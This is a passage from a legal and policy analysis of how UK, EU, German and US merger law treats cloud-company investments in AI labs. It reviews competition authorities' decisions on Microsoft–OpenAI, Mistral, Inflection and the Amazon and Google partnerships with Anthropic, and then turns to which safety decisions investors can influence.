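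Economic dependence alone doesn't establish material influence. In a 2013 case about the Channel Tunnel operator Eurotunnel, the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to the CMA's decisions, distinguished being economically dependent on a company from being subject to its influence. Exclusivity and close relations count only if they enable the investor to influence strategic commercial decisions. The CMA says any single factor could in principle establish material influence, but it will usually need a combination. A supply contract without a shareholding could therefore satisfy the test, though this is unlikely.

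The CMA also considers whether a company would avoid certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. For example, the lab might drop a plan to buy chips from a competitor of its cloud investor, even though nobody at the cloud company has mentioned the plan. That decision would be evidence of material influence, but it wouldn't satisfy a participation test.

### Convertible notes and non-voting shares

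When the CMA decides the date on which two businesses came under common control, section 27 of the Enterprise Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires it to ignore an option or conditional right until the holder exercises the option or the condition is met. The shares that a convertible note might become therefore don't count before conversion. The CMA can still consider whether the lab already depends on the investor for money.

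Even after a convertible note becomes shares, those shares may carry no votes, as at Anthropic. When the CMA was revising its guidance, the law firm Clifford Chance asked it to explain how convertible notes and non-voting shares might contribute to material influence. The published guidance has no separate rule for either. Under the guidance, financial dependence can count towards material influence even without formal rights, but an investor still can't tell how much dependence is enough.

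### When the CMA may review a deal

Material influence is only the first of three conditions for a relevant merger situation. The businesses must also be large enough or have a large enough share of a UK market, and the CMA must act in time.

There are three ways to meet the size condition under rules in force since January 2025. The CMA may review a deal if:

- the company that the investor is buying into has UK turnover of more than £100 million; or
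- the two businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some type of goods or services in the UK or a substantial part of it, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover of more than £10 million; or
- one business has at least 33% of the supply of some goods or services and UK turnover of more than £350 million, while the other has a connection with the UK.

The second route, the share of supply test, is the most flexible of the three because the CMA can choose how to describe the goods or services. When the drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, the CMA used the number of patents the companies had obtained as one basis for finding the test satisfied. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, the share of supply test gave the CMA its power to investigate in more than three-quarters of recent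 first-stage cases.

The third route could cover a cloud company that already has a third of a UK market and invests in a young lab with few UK sales. The two companies don't have to offer the same product. The UK once had special thresholds for targets working on artificial intelligence, but Parliament abolished them when it created a separate system for reviewing investments on national security grounds.

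After a deal takes effect, the CMA normally has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation. If the companies kept the deal secret, the four months start when the important facts become public or the CMA learns of them. A press release on the buyer's website, together with coverage in the national or trade press, is usually enough to make the facts public. Companies don't have to notify the CMA of most mergers, so it has to notice the important ones itself.

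Four months is a short time to judge a partnership that may develop over many years. A cloud company might buy a small stake in an obscure lab, supply a few chips and attract no attention. Five years later the lab may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and depend on the cloud company for most of its compute. By then the CMA can't review the original acquisition of material influence, as it acknowledged in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

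Merger review can start again if the investor moves up a level, from material influence to de facto control or from either of these to a controlling interest, because each move can create a new relevant merger situation. When an investor gains control through several transactions within two years, the CMA may treat them all as happening on the date of the last one. There is no new merger to review if an investor that already had material influence merely gains more of it, or if its de facto control falls to material influence.

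The strength of a finding depends on when the CMA makes it. During a first-stage investigation, which normally lasts up to 40 working days, the CMA needs only a reasonable belief that a relevant merger situation "may" exist. In an in-depth investigation, it has to decide whether one does exist. Anyone using a finding of material influence in a dispute about safety would need to check which standard the CMA applied.

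### Decisive influence in the EU

The European Commission reviews mergers under the EU Merger Regulation, which requires decisive influence. This is the ability to determine another company's strategic commercial behaviour, including by blocking strategic decisions. As in the UK, the investor need not have used this ability.

The UK and the EU also look at power over similar subjects. A right to veto the company's budget, business plan, major investments or choice of senior managers normally gives an investor decisive influence. In the UK, it may be enough that managers have to take the investor's wishes on these subjects seriously, while in the EU the investor must be able to impose its wishes or stop the company from acting. A power to block only exceptional steps, such as a change to the company's constitution, normally just protects a minority shareholder.

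Ryanair's stake in another airline, Aer Lingus, shows how much this difference can matter. Ryanair still owned almost 30% of Aer Lingus after the Commission blocked its takeover. The Commission decided that it couldn't make Ryanair sell those shares because they didn't give Ryanair control. The UK authority found that the same stake gave Ryanair material influence and ordered it to reduce its holding to 5%.

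Under the EU test, the Commission accepts that very important long-term supply agreements, or credit from a supplier, can in exceptional cases lead to control when combined with a structural link such as a shareholding. A supply contract alone isn't enough. A compute-for-equity deal includes both a supply contract and a shareholding, but the cloud company would still need to be able to determine the lab's strategy.

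Companies must notify the European Commission of a deal that gives an investor control if their turnover is high enough, and they cannot complete the deal until the Commission clears it. One of the two alternative sets of thresholds requires combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and EU turnover of more than €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. An investor that stays below decisive influence doesn't have to notify the Commission, however much it invests.

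### Germany and the United States

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review investments that give an investor less influence than EU merger law requires. The investment only has to give one company a "competitively significant influence" over another. This often means a stake of less than 25% with additional rights, such as a seat on the supervisory board. In 2008 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the Austrian group A-TEC from holding 13.75% of the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie.

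Under the German test, the influence has to rest on a relationship under company law, such as shares or board rights. A supply contract or loan may strengthen the influence but can't be its only basis. A cloud company that rented out all the chips a lab used would fall outside the test if it had no stake in the lab. The CMA could still consider whether the contract gave the company material influence.

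German law has a separate trigger for merger review at 25% of a company's capital or votes. Non-voting shares can count because capital alone is enough. Amazon would be just below this level, with 23.6% of Anthropic, if it converted all its notes. A deal must also either meet turnover thresholds or be worth more than €400 million and involve a target with substantial operations in Germany. The second option is meant for young companies that are valuable but have few sales.

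Section 7 of the US Clayton Act prohibits a company from acquiring any part of another company's shares or assets if the acquisition may substantially lessen competition. The authorities don't have to prove control or material influence, but the Act exempts shares that a company buys solely as an investment and doesn't use to reduce competition.

One of the best-known cases involved a supplier that owned part of its customer, much like a cloud investor in a lab. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold it paint and fabrics for cars. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake violated section 7 because it had helped du Pont win General Motors' business. The UK's four-month limit would have expired about thirty years before the government sued.

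A different statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, requires companies to notify the US authorities of many share purchases in advance. Its rules define control of a corporation as holding at least 50% of the voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. This definition is used mainly to determine which companies belong to the same group. An investor buying a stake well below 50% may still have to notify the authorities if the voting shares are worth more than $133.9 million, the main threshold for 2026.

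An investor doesn't have to notify the authorities when it buys non-voting shares or a convertible note, though it may have to before it converts the note into voting shares. A cloud company can therefore put billions of dollars into a lab without filing under this Act, as long as it receives no votes. The authorities could still challenge the investment under section 7, but they would have to find out about it in some other way.

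The table below compares the tests.

| Test | What the investor must have | What allows or requires a review | Can a supply contract alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: material influence | Ability to influence commercial policy materially | Reaching this level, plus a size threshold; four-month limit after completion | Possibly, but unlikely |
| UK: de facto control | Ability in practice to determine commercial policy | Reaching this level, plus the same thresholds and time limit | Possibly, but harder than for material influence |
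| UK: controlling interest | Generally more than 50% of votes | Reaching this level, plus the same thresholds and time limit | No |
| EU: decisive influence | Ability to determine or block strategic commercial behaviour | Gaining control, plus turnover thresholds; notification before completion | No; exceptionally, together with a structural link |
| Germany: competitively significant influence | Influence through shares or other company-law rights | Gaining such influence, plus turnover or deal-value thresholds | No |
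| US: Clayton Act section 7 | Any shares or assets of the other company | A possible substantial lessening of competition | No |
| US: notification rules | Voting shares or assets above a set value; control begins at 50% | More than $133.9m in 2026, with further conditions for smaller deals | No |

### Plans to change the UK tests

The UK government's consultation paper *Refining Our Competition Regime* (January 2026) described the tests for deciding whether the CMA can investigate a merger as "too open" and proposed putting the relevant factors into legislation. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), the legislation would set one closed list of factors for material influence and another for share of supply, so the CMA could no longer rely on whatever circumstances it thought important.

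Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* says the proposed list of factors for material influence includes a holding of 15% or more of the shares or votes. If non-voting shares count, Amazon's stake in Anthropic, at about 14.5%, is just below that threshold. But the list would also include commercial and financial arrangements, according to Paul Hastings' *UK government launches consultation to refine competition regime*, so the CMA could still consider a lab's dependence on its investor for compute or money.

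Lawyers disagree about whether this is a good result. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* supports closed lists but argues that the proposals "do not go far enough" to make the CMA's powers predictable. The CMA welcomed the proposals as specific refinements and warned that more fundamental changes could create uncertainty.

In May 2026 the UK government included a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, its list of planned laws. Norton Rose Fulbright doubts, in *Pushing ahead*, that the changes to the merger tests will make much difference in practice, because so many factors would remain. That seems right for cloud investors, whose shares, board rights, loans and supply contracts would all still be relevant. At the end of October 2026, the government's web page for *Refining our competition regime* still listed the responses as under analysis. By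 then Keir Starmer's government, which had issued the proposals, had left office.

### The Nvidia case in the EU

The EU faces the different problem of how to review a deal that gives a buyer full control of a company with very little turnover. In 2024 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers share AI chips between tasks. Run:ai's turnover was too small for the deal to meet the EU's thresholds. Italy's competition authority called in the deal under a national power that covers smaller deals, then asked the Commission to review it.

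The Commission agreed to review Nvidia's purchase at the end of October 2024. Almost two months earlier, the EU Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that member states can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. Italy did have the power to review Nvidia's purchase but could choose whether to use it, and Nvidia argues that companies can't predict when an authority will choose to do so. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia still challenged the Commission's right to review it, and the EU courts are due to rule on 16 December 2026.

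If Nvidia loses, the Commission will find it easier to review purchases of small AI companies on referral from national authorities. This would have little effect on most cloud providers' investments in labs, because a member state can refer a deal only if the deal gives the buyer control as EU law defines it. Whichever side wins, the Commission still could not review a minority stake that doesn't confer decisive influence.

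## What competition authorities found about the cloud-AI partnerships

Since 2023, competition authorities in the UK, Germany and the EU have examined several partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. None of these merger reviews led an authority to block a deal or impose conditions. Most ended because the authority decided it had no power to review the deal. An authority could reach that decision even when it thought the investor had considerable influence.

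The CMA's 5 March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI contains the most evidence about how such influence works. Both companies had to answer the CMA's questions, and its staff read their internal documents. The published version omits many details at the companies' request, sometimes including what Microsoft did, so readers cannot check some of the CMA's conclusions.

### Why the CMA investigated Microsoft and OpenAI

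Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. The CMA didn't think the deal worth investigating, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023, shortly after agreeing to invest another $10 billion, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements hadn't changed this.

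The events of November 2023 changed its mind. At the time, a non-profit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three of the directors ran OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

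Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened in a public petition to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

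Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, yet it seemed to have helped reverse the board's most important decision within four days. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 to find out whether Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control. It was concerned about competition, because Microsoft might use control of OpenAI to restrict rival cloud or office software companies' access to OpenAI's models.

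### Microsoft's part in Altman's return

After reading the internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft and without consulting it. Over the following days, Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. Its only direct contact with the board was a few exchanges between one Microsoft executive and one director. Altman passed the proposed names for the new board to Microsoft, but Microsoft did not play a decisive role in choosing them.

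The CMA also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. But Altman, OpenAI's executives and its staff had also put pressure on the board, and the CMA considered each of their contributions important. Microsoft's support may therefore have been necessary without giving it control over the result.

Although merger law concerns what an investor is able to do, the CMA had to look closely at what Microsoft had done. Microsoft would probably satisfy a test of participation in the choice of OpenAI's chief executive, because hiring Altman and offering jobs to his colleagues supported his efforts to return. It didn't satisfy the test for de facto control, which requires an investor to be able to determine policy.

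Microsoft's influence that week came from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, not from a vote or a veto, so a check of its formal rights alone would have missed it. The offer was presumably credible because Microsoft had the money, the compute and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Staff could expect to continue much the same work there. The board could still stand by its decision, but it risked losing most of the lab's staff.

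### Investment and governance

The CMA then considered three possible sources of influence or control. The first was Microsoft's investment. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had put in more than $13 billion, but it had few formal rights. The non-profit controlled OpenAI's strategy and daily management, and Microsoft's vetoes were generally limited to the usual ones that protect an investor's money. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements no longer included that right.

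In practice Microsoft had more influence than these rights suggest. Its executives were in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found that Microsoft had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. Some of the evidence predates the 2023 agreements. The published text doesn't show what Microsoft wanted or whether it got it.

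OpenAI planned to reorganise itself as a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose alongside profit, and Microsoft had rights over the plan. A right to approve a reorganisation gives an investor little leverage until the company badly wants to reorganise. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights to increase its influence. The CMA regarded the right as a type of ordinary investor protection, which it normally gives almost no weight, but it thought the way Microsoft may have used this one was consistent with a high degree of influence.

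Microsoft's influence also appeared to have limits. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and the board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and banks agreed to lend it up to $4.4 billion. Microsoft invested in the same round, but the CMA concluded that OpenAI now depended less on Microsoft for money.

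### Compute supply

For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute, while OpenAI's need for compute grew rapidly. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, which might make OpenAI less inclined to act independently. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The published text omits what Microsoft did, so we can't tell whether it refused something, delayed it or set a price.

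Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. It also let OpenAI build additional capacity with others, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a new company that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Stargate's funders included SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. OpenAI also promised to buy more from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

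Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, so it lost more influence over the compute OpenAI needed to build new models than over the compute needed to sell them. This difference matters for safety because a supplier of training compute can affect how soon a more dangerous model exists, while a supplier of API compute can affect how widely customers use an existing model.

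The CMA accepted that the January changes reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, but concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

### Technology and commercial rights

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, apart from the rights OpenAI kept for itself and certain exceptions, including AGI. Both companies could build products on the technology, subject to restrictions, and their contract required consent for some commercial activities. In March 2024 they described these consent provisions to the CMA. Its staff then found many instances in the internal documents that evidently didn't match the description, but the published text omits both the description and the instances.

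The remaining examples are mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, but the CMA didn't say in the published text that Microsoft stopped it, and the other company built its product anyway, using OpenAI's API. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices, and Microsoft eventually seems to have been content for OpenAI to make that deal. OpenAI evidently took Microsoft's wishes into account when it dealt with Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft didn't always object.

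OpenAI also competed directly with its investor, Microsoft. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed at Microsoft's existing business customers. In May 2024 it announced features that worked with both Google Drive and Microsoft's file storage. OpenAI itself decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

### How the companies' accounts differed

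At first OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. It stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. In September 2024, however, it described potential levers that Microsoft had through five critical inputs (not named in the published text) and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them.

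OpenAI may have learned more about its own position in the meantime, but it also had a reason to change its emphasis. It was about to bring in new investors, reorganise its business and get more freedom to buy compute elsewhere. It had to deal with Microsoft on all three, so it stood to benefit if the authority thought Microsoft was too powerful.

In May 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The admission carried little risk, because by then the CMA was far too late to review influence acquired in 2019.

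A safety regulator should expect similar difficulties. After the hospital attack, the lab might stress that its investor had pressed hard for an early release, and the investor might stress that the lab had always been independent. Documents written before the dispute would be better evidence than either account. The CMA had such documents, but it was reading them for signs of commercial influence. OpenAI's statement about safety work is one of the decision's few remarks about safety, and the published summary of OpenAI's later account doesn't mention the subject.

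### Why a high degree of influence gave the CMA no power

The CMA started from the view that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The deadline for reviewing that influence had long passed, so the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

The CMA treats each level of control as a range, and it placed Microsoft towards the top of the lowest level, with a "high degree of material influence". But OpenAI had bought compute elsewhere, found new investors and pursued deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not currently control OpenAI's policy. Microsoft's level of control hadn't changed, so there was no new merger situation and the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

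The CMA therefore never decided whether OpenAI was large enough in the UK or whether the partnership harmed competition. It did not clear the partnership, and it wrote that its decision wasn't a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

The CMA's conclusion against de facto control is fairly strong for the date on which it was reached, because at this first stage the CMA needed only to believe that Microsoft might have such control, and it didn't. The finding of material influence was tested less, because Microsoft had already conceded the point. The CMA also found, though the law didn't require it to, that Microsoft had exercised its influence since 2019 and had used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives. This is evidence that Microsoft not only could influence OpenAI but did, though only in commercial policy.

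### A partnership that changed during the review

The CMA took fifteen months to reach a decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but according to its timetable it launched the formal inquiry on 4 March 2025, only a day before announcing the decision. The partnership had loosened by then, because Microsoft had given up its board observer and most of its exclusivity over new compute, and OpenAI had found other investors. The CMA relied on these changes. Macfarlanes suggested that the companies may have made some of them in response to the CMA's review, but they also had commercial reasons, since OpenAI needed more compute and more money than before.

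If the inquiry encouraged the changes, it made OpenAI more independent without the CMA using its powers. But the CMA assessed only the partnership "in its current form". It didn't decide whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023 or 2024, when OpenAI had fewer alternatives. It gave particular weight to the recent changes when explaining why Microsoft didn't currently have control.

That makes the decision harder to use in a dispute about past harm. Suppose the cloud company in the hospital case was the lab's only supplier when the lab trained and released the model, and the two companies ended this arrangement a year later. A competition authority reviewing the partnership after the change might find no control, but a court deciding who should answer for the attack would need to know how much influence the cloud company had on the day of the release.

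### Microsoft and Mistral: the dependency test

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI*, a decision of 17 May 2024, the CMA first explained when a compute contract can give an investor material influence over an AI developer. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, had agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its main commercial models there. Microsoft had invested €15 million in bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares.

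Under the CMA's dependency test, a compute contract may confer material influence if it makes the developer dependent on the supplier in a way that lets the supplier materially influence the developer's commercial policy. The CMA looks for exclusivity that locks the developer in and for terms that limit its commercial freedom, such as restrictions on how it sells its technology. It applies the same test to distribution contracts, under which a cloud company offers the developer's models to its own customers.

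Mistral did not depend on Microsoft for compute or distribution. Microsoft's contract covered a fairly modest part of the compute Mistral had arranged to buy, and customers could also get Mistral's models from Amazon, the data company Snowflake and Mistral itself. Mistral also didn't need Microsoft's consent for its business decisions. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral.

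The cloud company in the hospital case comes much closer, because it supplied most of the compute used to train the model, and the lab might well depend on it. To meet the whole test, the cloud company would also have to be able to use that dependence to influence what the lab sells, to whom or on what terms.

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the test so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any investment by a large technology company in an AI developer, and warned that this could discourage investment. The criticism of vagueness is fair, since the CMA didn't say what share of compute makes a developer dependent on its supplier. The worry about breadth looks less serious now, because six months later the CMA examined Google, a much more important supplier to Anthropic than Microsoft was to Mistral, and found no material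 influence either.

### Microsoft and Inflection: hiring a team

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and almost everyone else at Inflection, a start-up that made the chatbot Pi. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders wouldn't sue over the hiring. Inflection continued under new managers and kept its products.

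The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treated the deal as a merger. Microsoft had argued that it was ordinary recruitment, because employees decided individually whether to accept its offers and the deal didn't depend on how many did. The CMA reasoned that the team was the core of the business, since AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people keep developing it. Microsoft had acquired people who already had projects, shared knowledge and ways of working together, and who could carry on inside Microsoft. Hiring engineers one at a time wouldn't have achieved this. The CMA said that acquiring such a team could count as a merger even without the licence.

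On this reasoning, Microsoft would probably have acquired much of OpenAI's business if OpenAI's staff had carried out their November 2023 threat to join Microsoft. The question of influence without ownership would then largely have disappeared.

The CMA still had to show that Microsoft and Inflection together had at least 25% of some UK market. It measured visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products, on the basis that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. ChatGPT presumably accounted for most of the total, since Inflection added less than five percentage points. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors didn't regard it as a serious threat.

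The CMA's treatment of ChatGPT is the closest any of these decisions comes to making an investor answer for a lab's product. But the CMA only needed to know how much of the market might act together, and two companies can do that even if only one of them decides how to test a model. The decision therefore doesn't establish that Microsoft was responsible for what ChatGPT told its users.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

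Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by March 2024, through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It also had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The separate summary of the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) includes another right, which the full text omits. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a competing offer. This right could make it harder for a rival to buy Anthropic, though it wouldn't help Amazon run the lab.

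The CMA said that rights to consult and advise could in principle contribute to material influence. It didn't decide whether they gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic, because the deal didn't meet the size condition. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million then required, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together had a 25% share. Amazon had consistently denied having material influence. NECN, a US news channel, quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that Amazon had neither a board seat nor an observer.

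That gap could matter if the CMA reviewed Amazon's stake again. Anthropic's UK turnover is now almost certainly above the current threshold of £100 million, since that amount is less than 0.2% of its worldwide revenue at the late-2026 pace. If Amazon gained material influence through its later investments, the CMA might have a new merger situation to review. But if Amazon already had that influence in 2024, the CMA would be too late to review it and could act only if Amazon gained de facto control. The 2024 decision doesn't establish which is true.

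The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), published two months after the Amazon decision, did assess influence. Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes, supplied compute and distributed Anthropic's models. It too had consultation rights, set out in a side letter (a separate private agreement) that the two companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of these rights only eighteen months later, in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's investment. A safety regulator that relies on public announcements may never learn of such rights.

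The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and its contracts didn't require Anthropic to ask for Google's consent. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in setting its commercial policy. The two companies had a lot of contact, but most of it was technical and concerned supplying compute and distributing models. Anthropic also seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company.

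The CMA's reasoning depends partly on Anthropic having several investors. Others had the same or similar consultation rights as Google, and the CMA noted that their interests in Anthropic's strategy might differ from Google's. It also noted that Anthropic could listen to Amazon, which knew the industry as well as Google did. This reasoning makes sense for competition, because Google might want Anthropic to favour Google's cloud, but Amazon would want the opposite.

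It works less well for safety. If both investors earn more when Anthropic releases a model sooner, both may press for an earlier release, which could add to the pressure on the lab. Both may also press for caution if a disaster would damage their investments. A finding that no single investor has material influence doesn't rule out strong influence from all of them together.

Of the UK decisions, the one on Google's partnership offers the best evidence that a cloud company can invest in a lab without influencing it, because the CMA looked for influence in a large number of internal documents and didn't find it. But the decision describes the partnership as of November 2024, when Google had invested far less than the roughly $33 billion it has put in since.

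### The German and EU positions

Germany's Bundeskartellamt reached a view on Microsoft and OpenAI before the CMA opened its investigation. Its *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, issued on 15 November 2023, assumed that Microsoft had gained a competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. But OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany until 2023, so Microsoft hadn't needed to notify the authority of its earlier investments. By the time OpenAI had such operations, Microsoft already had its influence, and the authority didn't think the 2023 investment had increased it.

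The Bundeskartellamt said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence increased. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman two days later.

The UK and German authorities both thought that Microsoft had real influence over OpenAI, but neither could use merger law against it. Microsoft gained that influence when OpenAI was too small to be worth reviewing, or too small to review at all, and once OpenAI had become important there was no new acquisition to examine.

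The European Commission began its own review in 2023. In June 2024 its competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said in a speech that the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired "control on a lasting basis" over OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, 2024). This is consistent with the UK and German findings of influence short of control, because control under EU law requires decisive influence.

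Vestager said that officials were asking Microsoft's competitors whether the company's exclusivity clauses with OpenAI harmed competition (Fortune, 2024). The rules on anticompetitive agreements apply to contracts between independent companies, so the Commission could examine the clauses without showing that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The German authority had made a similar point about the rules governing the two companies' cooperation.

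Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also considered the Inflection deal. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it agreed with the CMA that hiring the team amounted to a merger and called it a de facto takeover. The price was above €400 million, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users for the authority to review the deal.

The table below lists the outcomes in order of date.

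| Deal | Authority and date | Influence found | Why the merger review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Germany, November 2023 | Competitively significant influence since 2019, or 2021 at the latest | Too little business in Germany at first; no deeper influence later |
| Microsoft–Mistral | UK, May 2024 | No material influence | No relevant merger situation |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | EU, June 2024 | No lasting control | No merger under EU law |
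| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, September 2024 | Control of the team and its work | Cleared, with no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Undecided | Turnover and market share too small |
| Google–Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | No material influence | No relevant merger situation |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Germany, November 2024 | De facto takeover | Too few users in Germany |
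| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK, March 2025 | High degree of material influence since 2019; no de facto control | Influence from 2019 out of time; no rise to a higher level |

### Reviews in 2026

Amazon's investment in OpenAI, announced in February 2026, raises many of the same questions. Any influence Amazon has would be new, so it would not be out of time for the reason that protected Microsoft. But the four-month deadline may have passed, depending on when the deal took effect and when Amazon gained any influence. OpenAI also has several other suppliers and investors, which would make dependence on Amazon harder to prove.

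By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a UK review of this deal, but the CMA may still have considered it. The CMA decided not to investigate Microsoft's 2023 investment based on a briefing note, and it could handle another partnership just as quietly.

The CMA has acted more visibly on the cloud market itself. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the CMA told Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft in October to make it easier for customers to switch providers, although both had already cut their switching fees. This could affect how much influence a supplier has over an AI lab, even though it wasn't a review of an AI partnership, because a lab that can move its work cheaply has less to fear from a dispute with its cloud provider.

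### The dispute over the outcomes

Companies and campaigners had set out opposing views before most of these decisions. In Article 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), a coalition of civil society groups called the deals involving Inflection, Mistral and Anthropic the next wave of "roll-ups" (buying up many smaller companies in one industry). The coalition wanted the CMA to investigate such partnerships because it feared a few companies would come to dominate AI.

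People who make such complaints often suspect that companies design partnerships to get the benefits of a merger without a merger review. Vestager shared the concern. AP quoted her as saying that partnerships must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other".

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, saw no reason to think that Amazon could materially influence Anthropic's commercial strategy. CCIA (2024) told the CMA that Amazon had bought only a minority stake, that Anthropic remained a separate company, and that the deal included no promise of exclusivity. It also said that Anthropic's models would be available on Amazon's platform alongside those of other developers.

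The Google decision supports much of this argument, since the CMA found no material influence where the investor had no votes and the lab had other suppliers. But the CMA added that a lack of exclusivity doesn't by itself rule out material influence. The Microsoft decision shows the risk of relying on formal rights, because Microsoft had few of them but a high degree of influence. That case involved exclusive contracts, though, so it doesn't refute the narrower argument about minority stakes without exclusivity.

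Campaigners can point out that the CMA often stopped before reaching the question they cared about. It assessed effects on competition only in the Inflection deal. It found no influence in the Mistral and Google cases, left Amazon's influence undecided, and couldn't act on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

The findings don't prove that the companies structured their deals to avoid review. Issuing non-voting shares and using several suppliers make material influence harder to establish, but they also protect a lab that wants to stay independent. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't buy Inflection outright because it had no use for a second chatbot, which is a plausible commercial reason. An authority would need documents showing the companies' reasons to establish a motive, but it doesn't have to establish one because the merger tests depend on what an investor can do.

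## Who makes the safety decisions at a lab with powerful investors

The competition authorities studied how investors affected what a lab sells, whom it works with and where it gets money and compute. They had little reason to ask who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. In the hospital case, we have to examine each decision that led to the attack separately, because the cloud company may have influenced some strongly and others not at all.

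### Seven decisions over a model's life

A lab decides whether to start training a model, and whether to pause if something worrying appears. It decides how to test the model, how to protect the weights from theft, and when to release it. After release, it may restrict what users can do with the model or withdraw it. If something goes wrong, it must decide whether to report the incident and to whom.

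An investor can affect each decision through formal authority or practical power. Formal authority is the right to make or forbid a decision under the law, a company's constitution or a contract. Practical power is the ability to speed up or delay the decision without that right. Access to information matters too, because an investor can't sensibly object to a release if it hasn't seen the test results.

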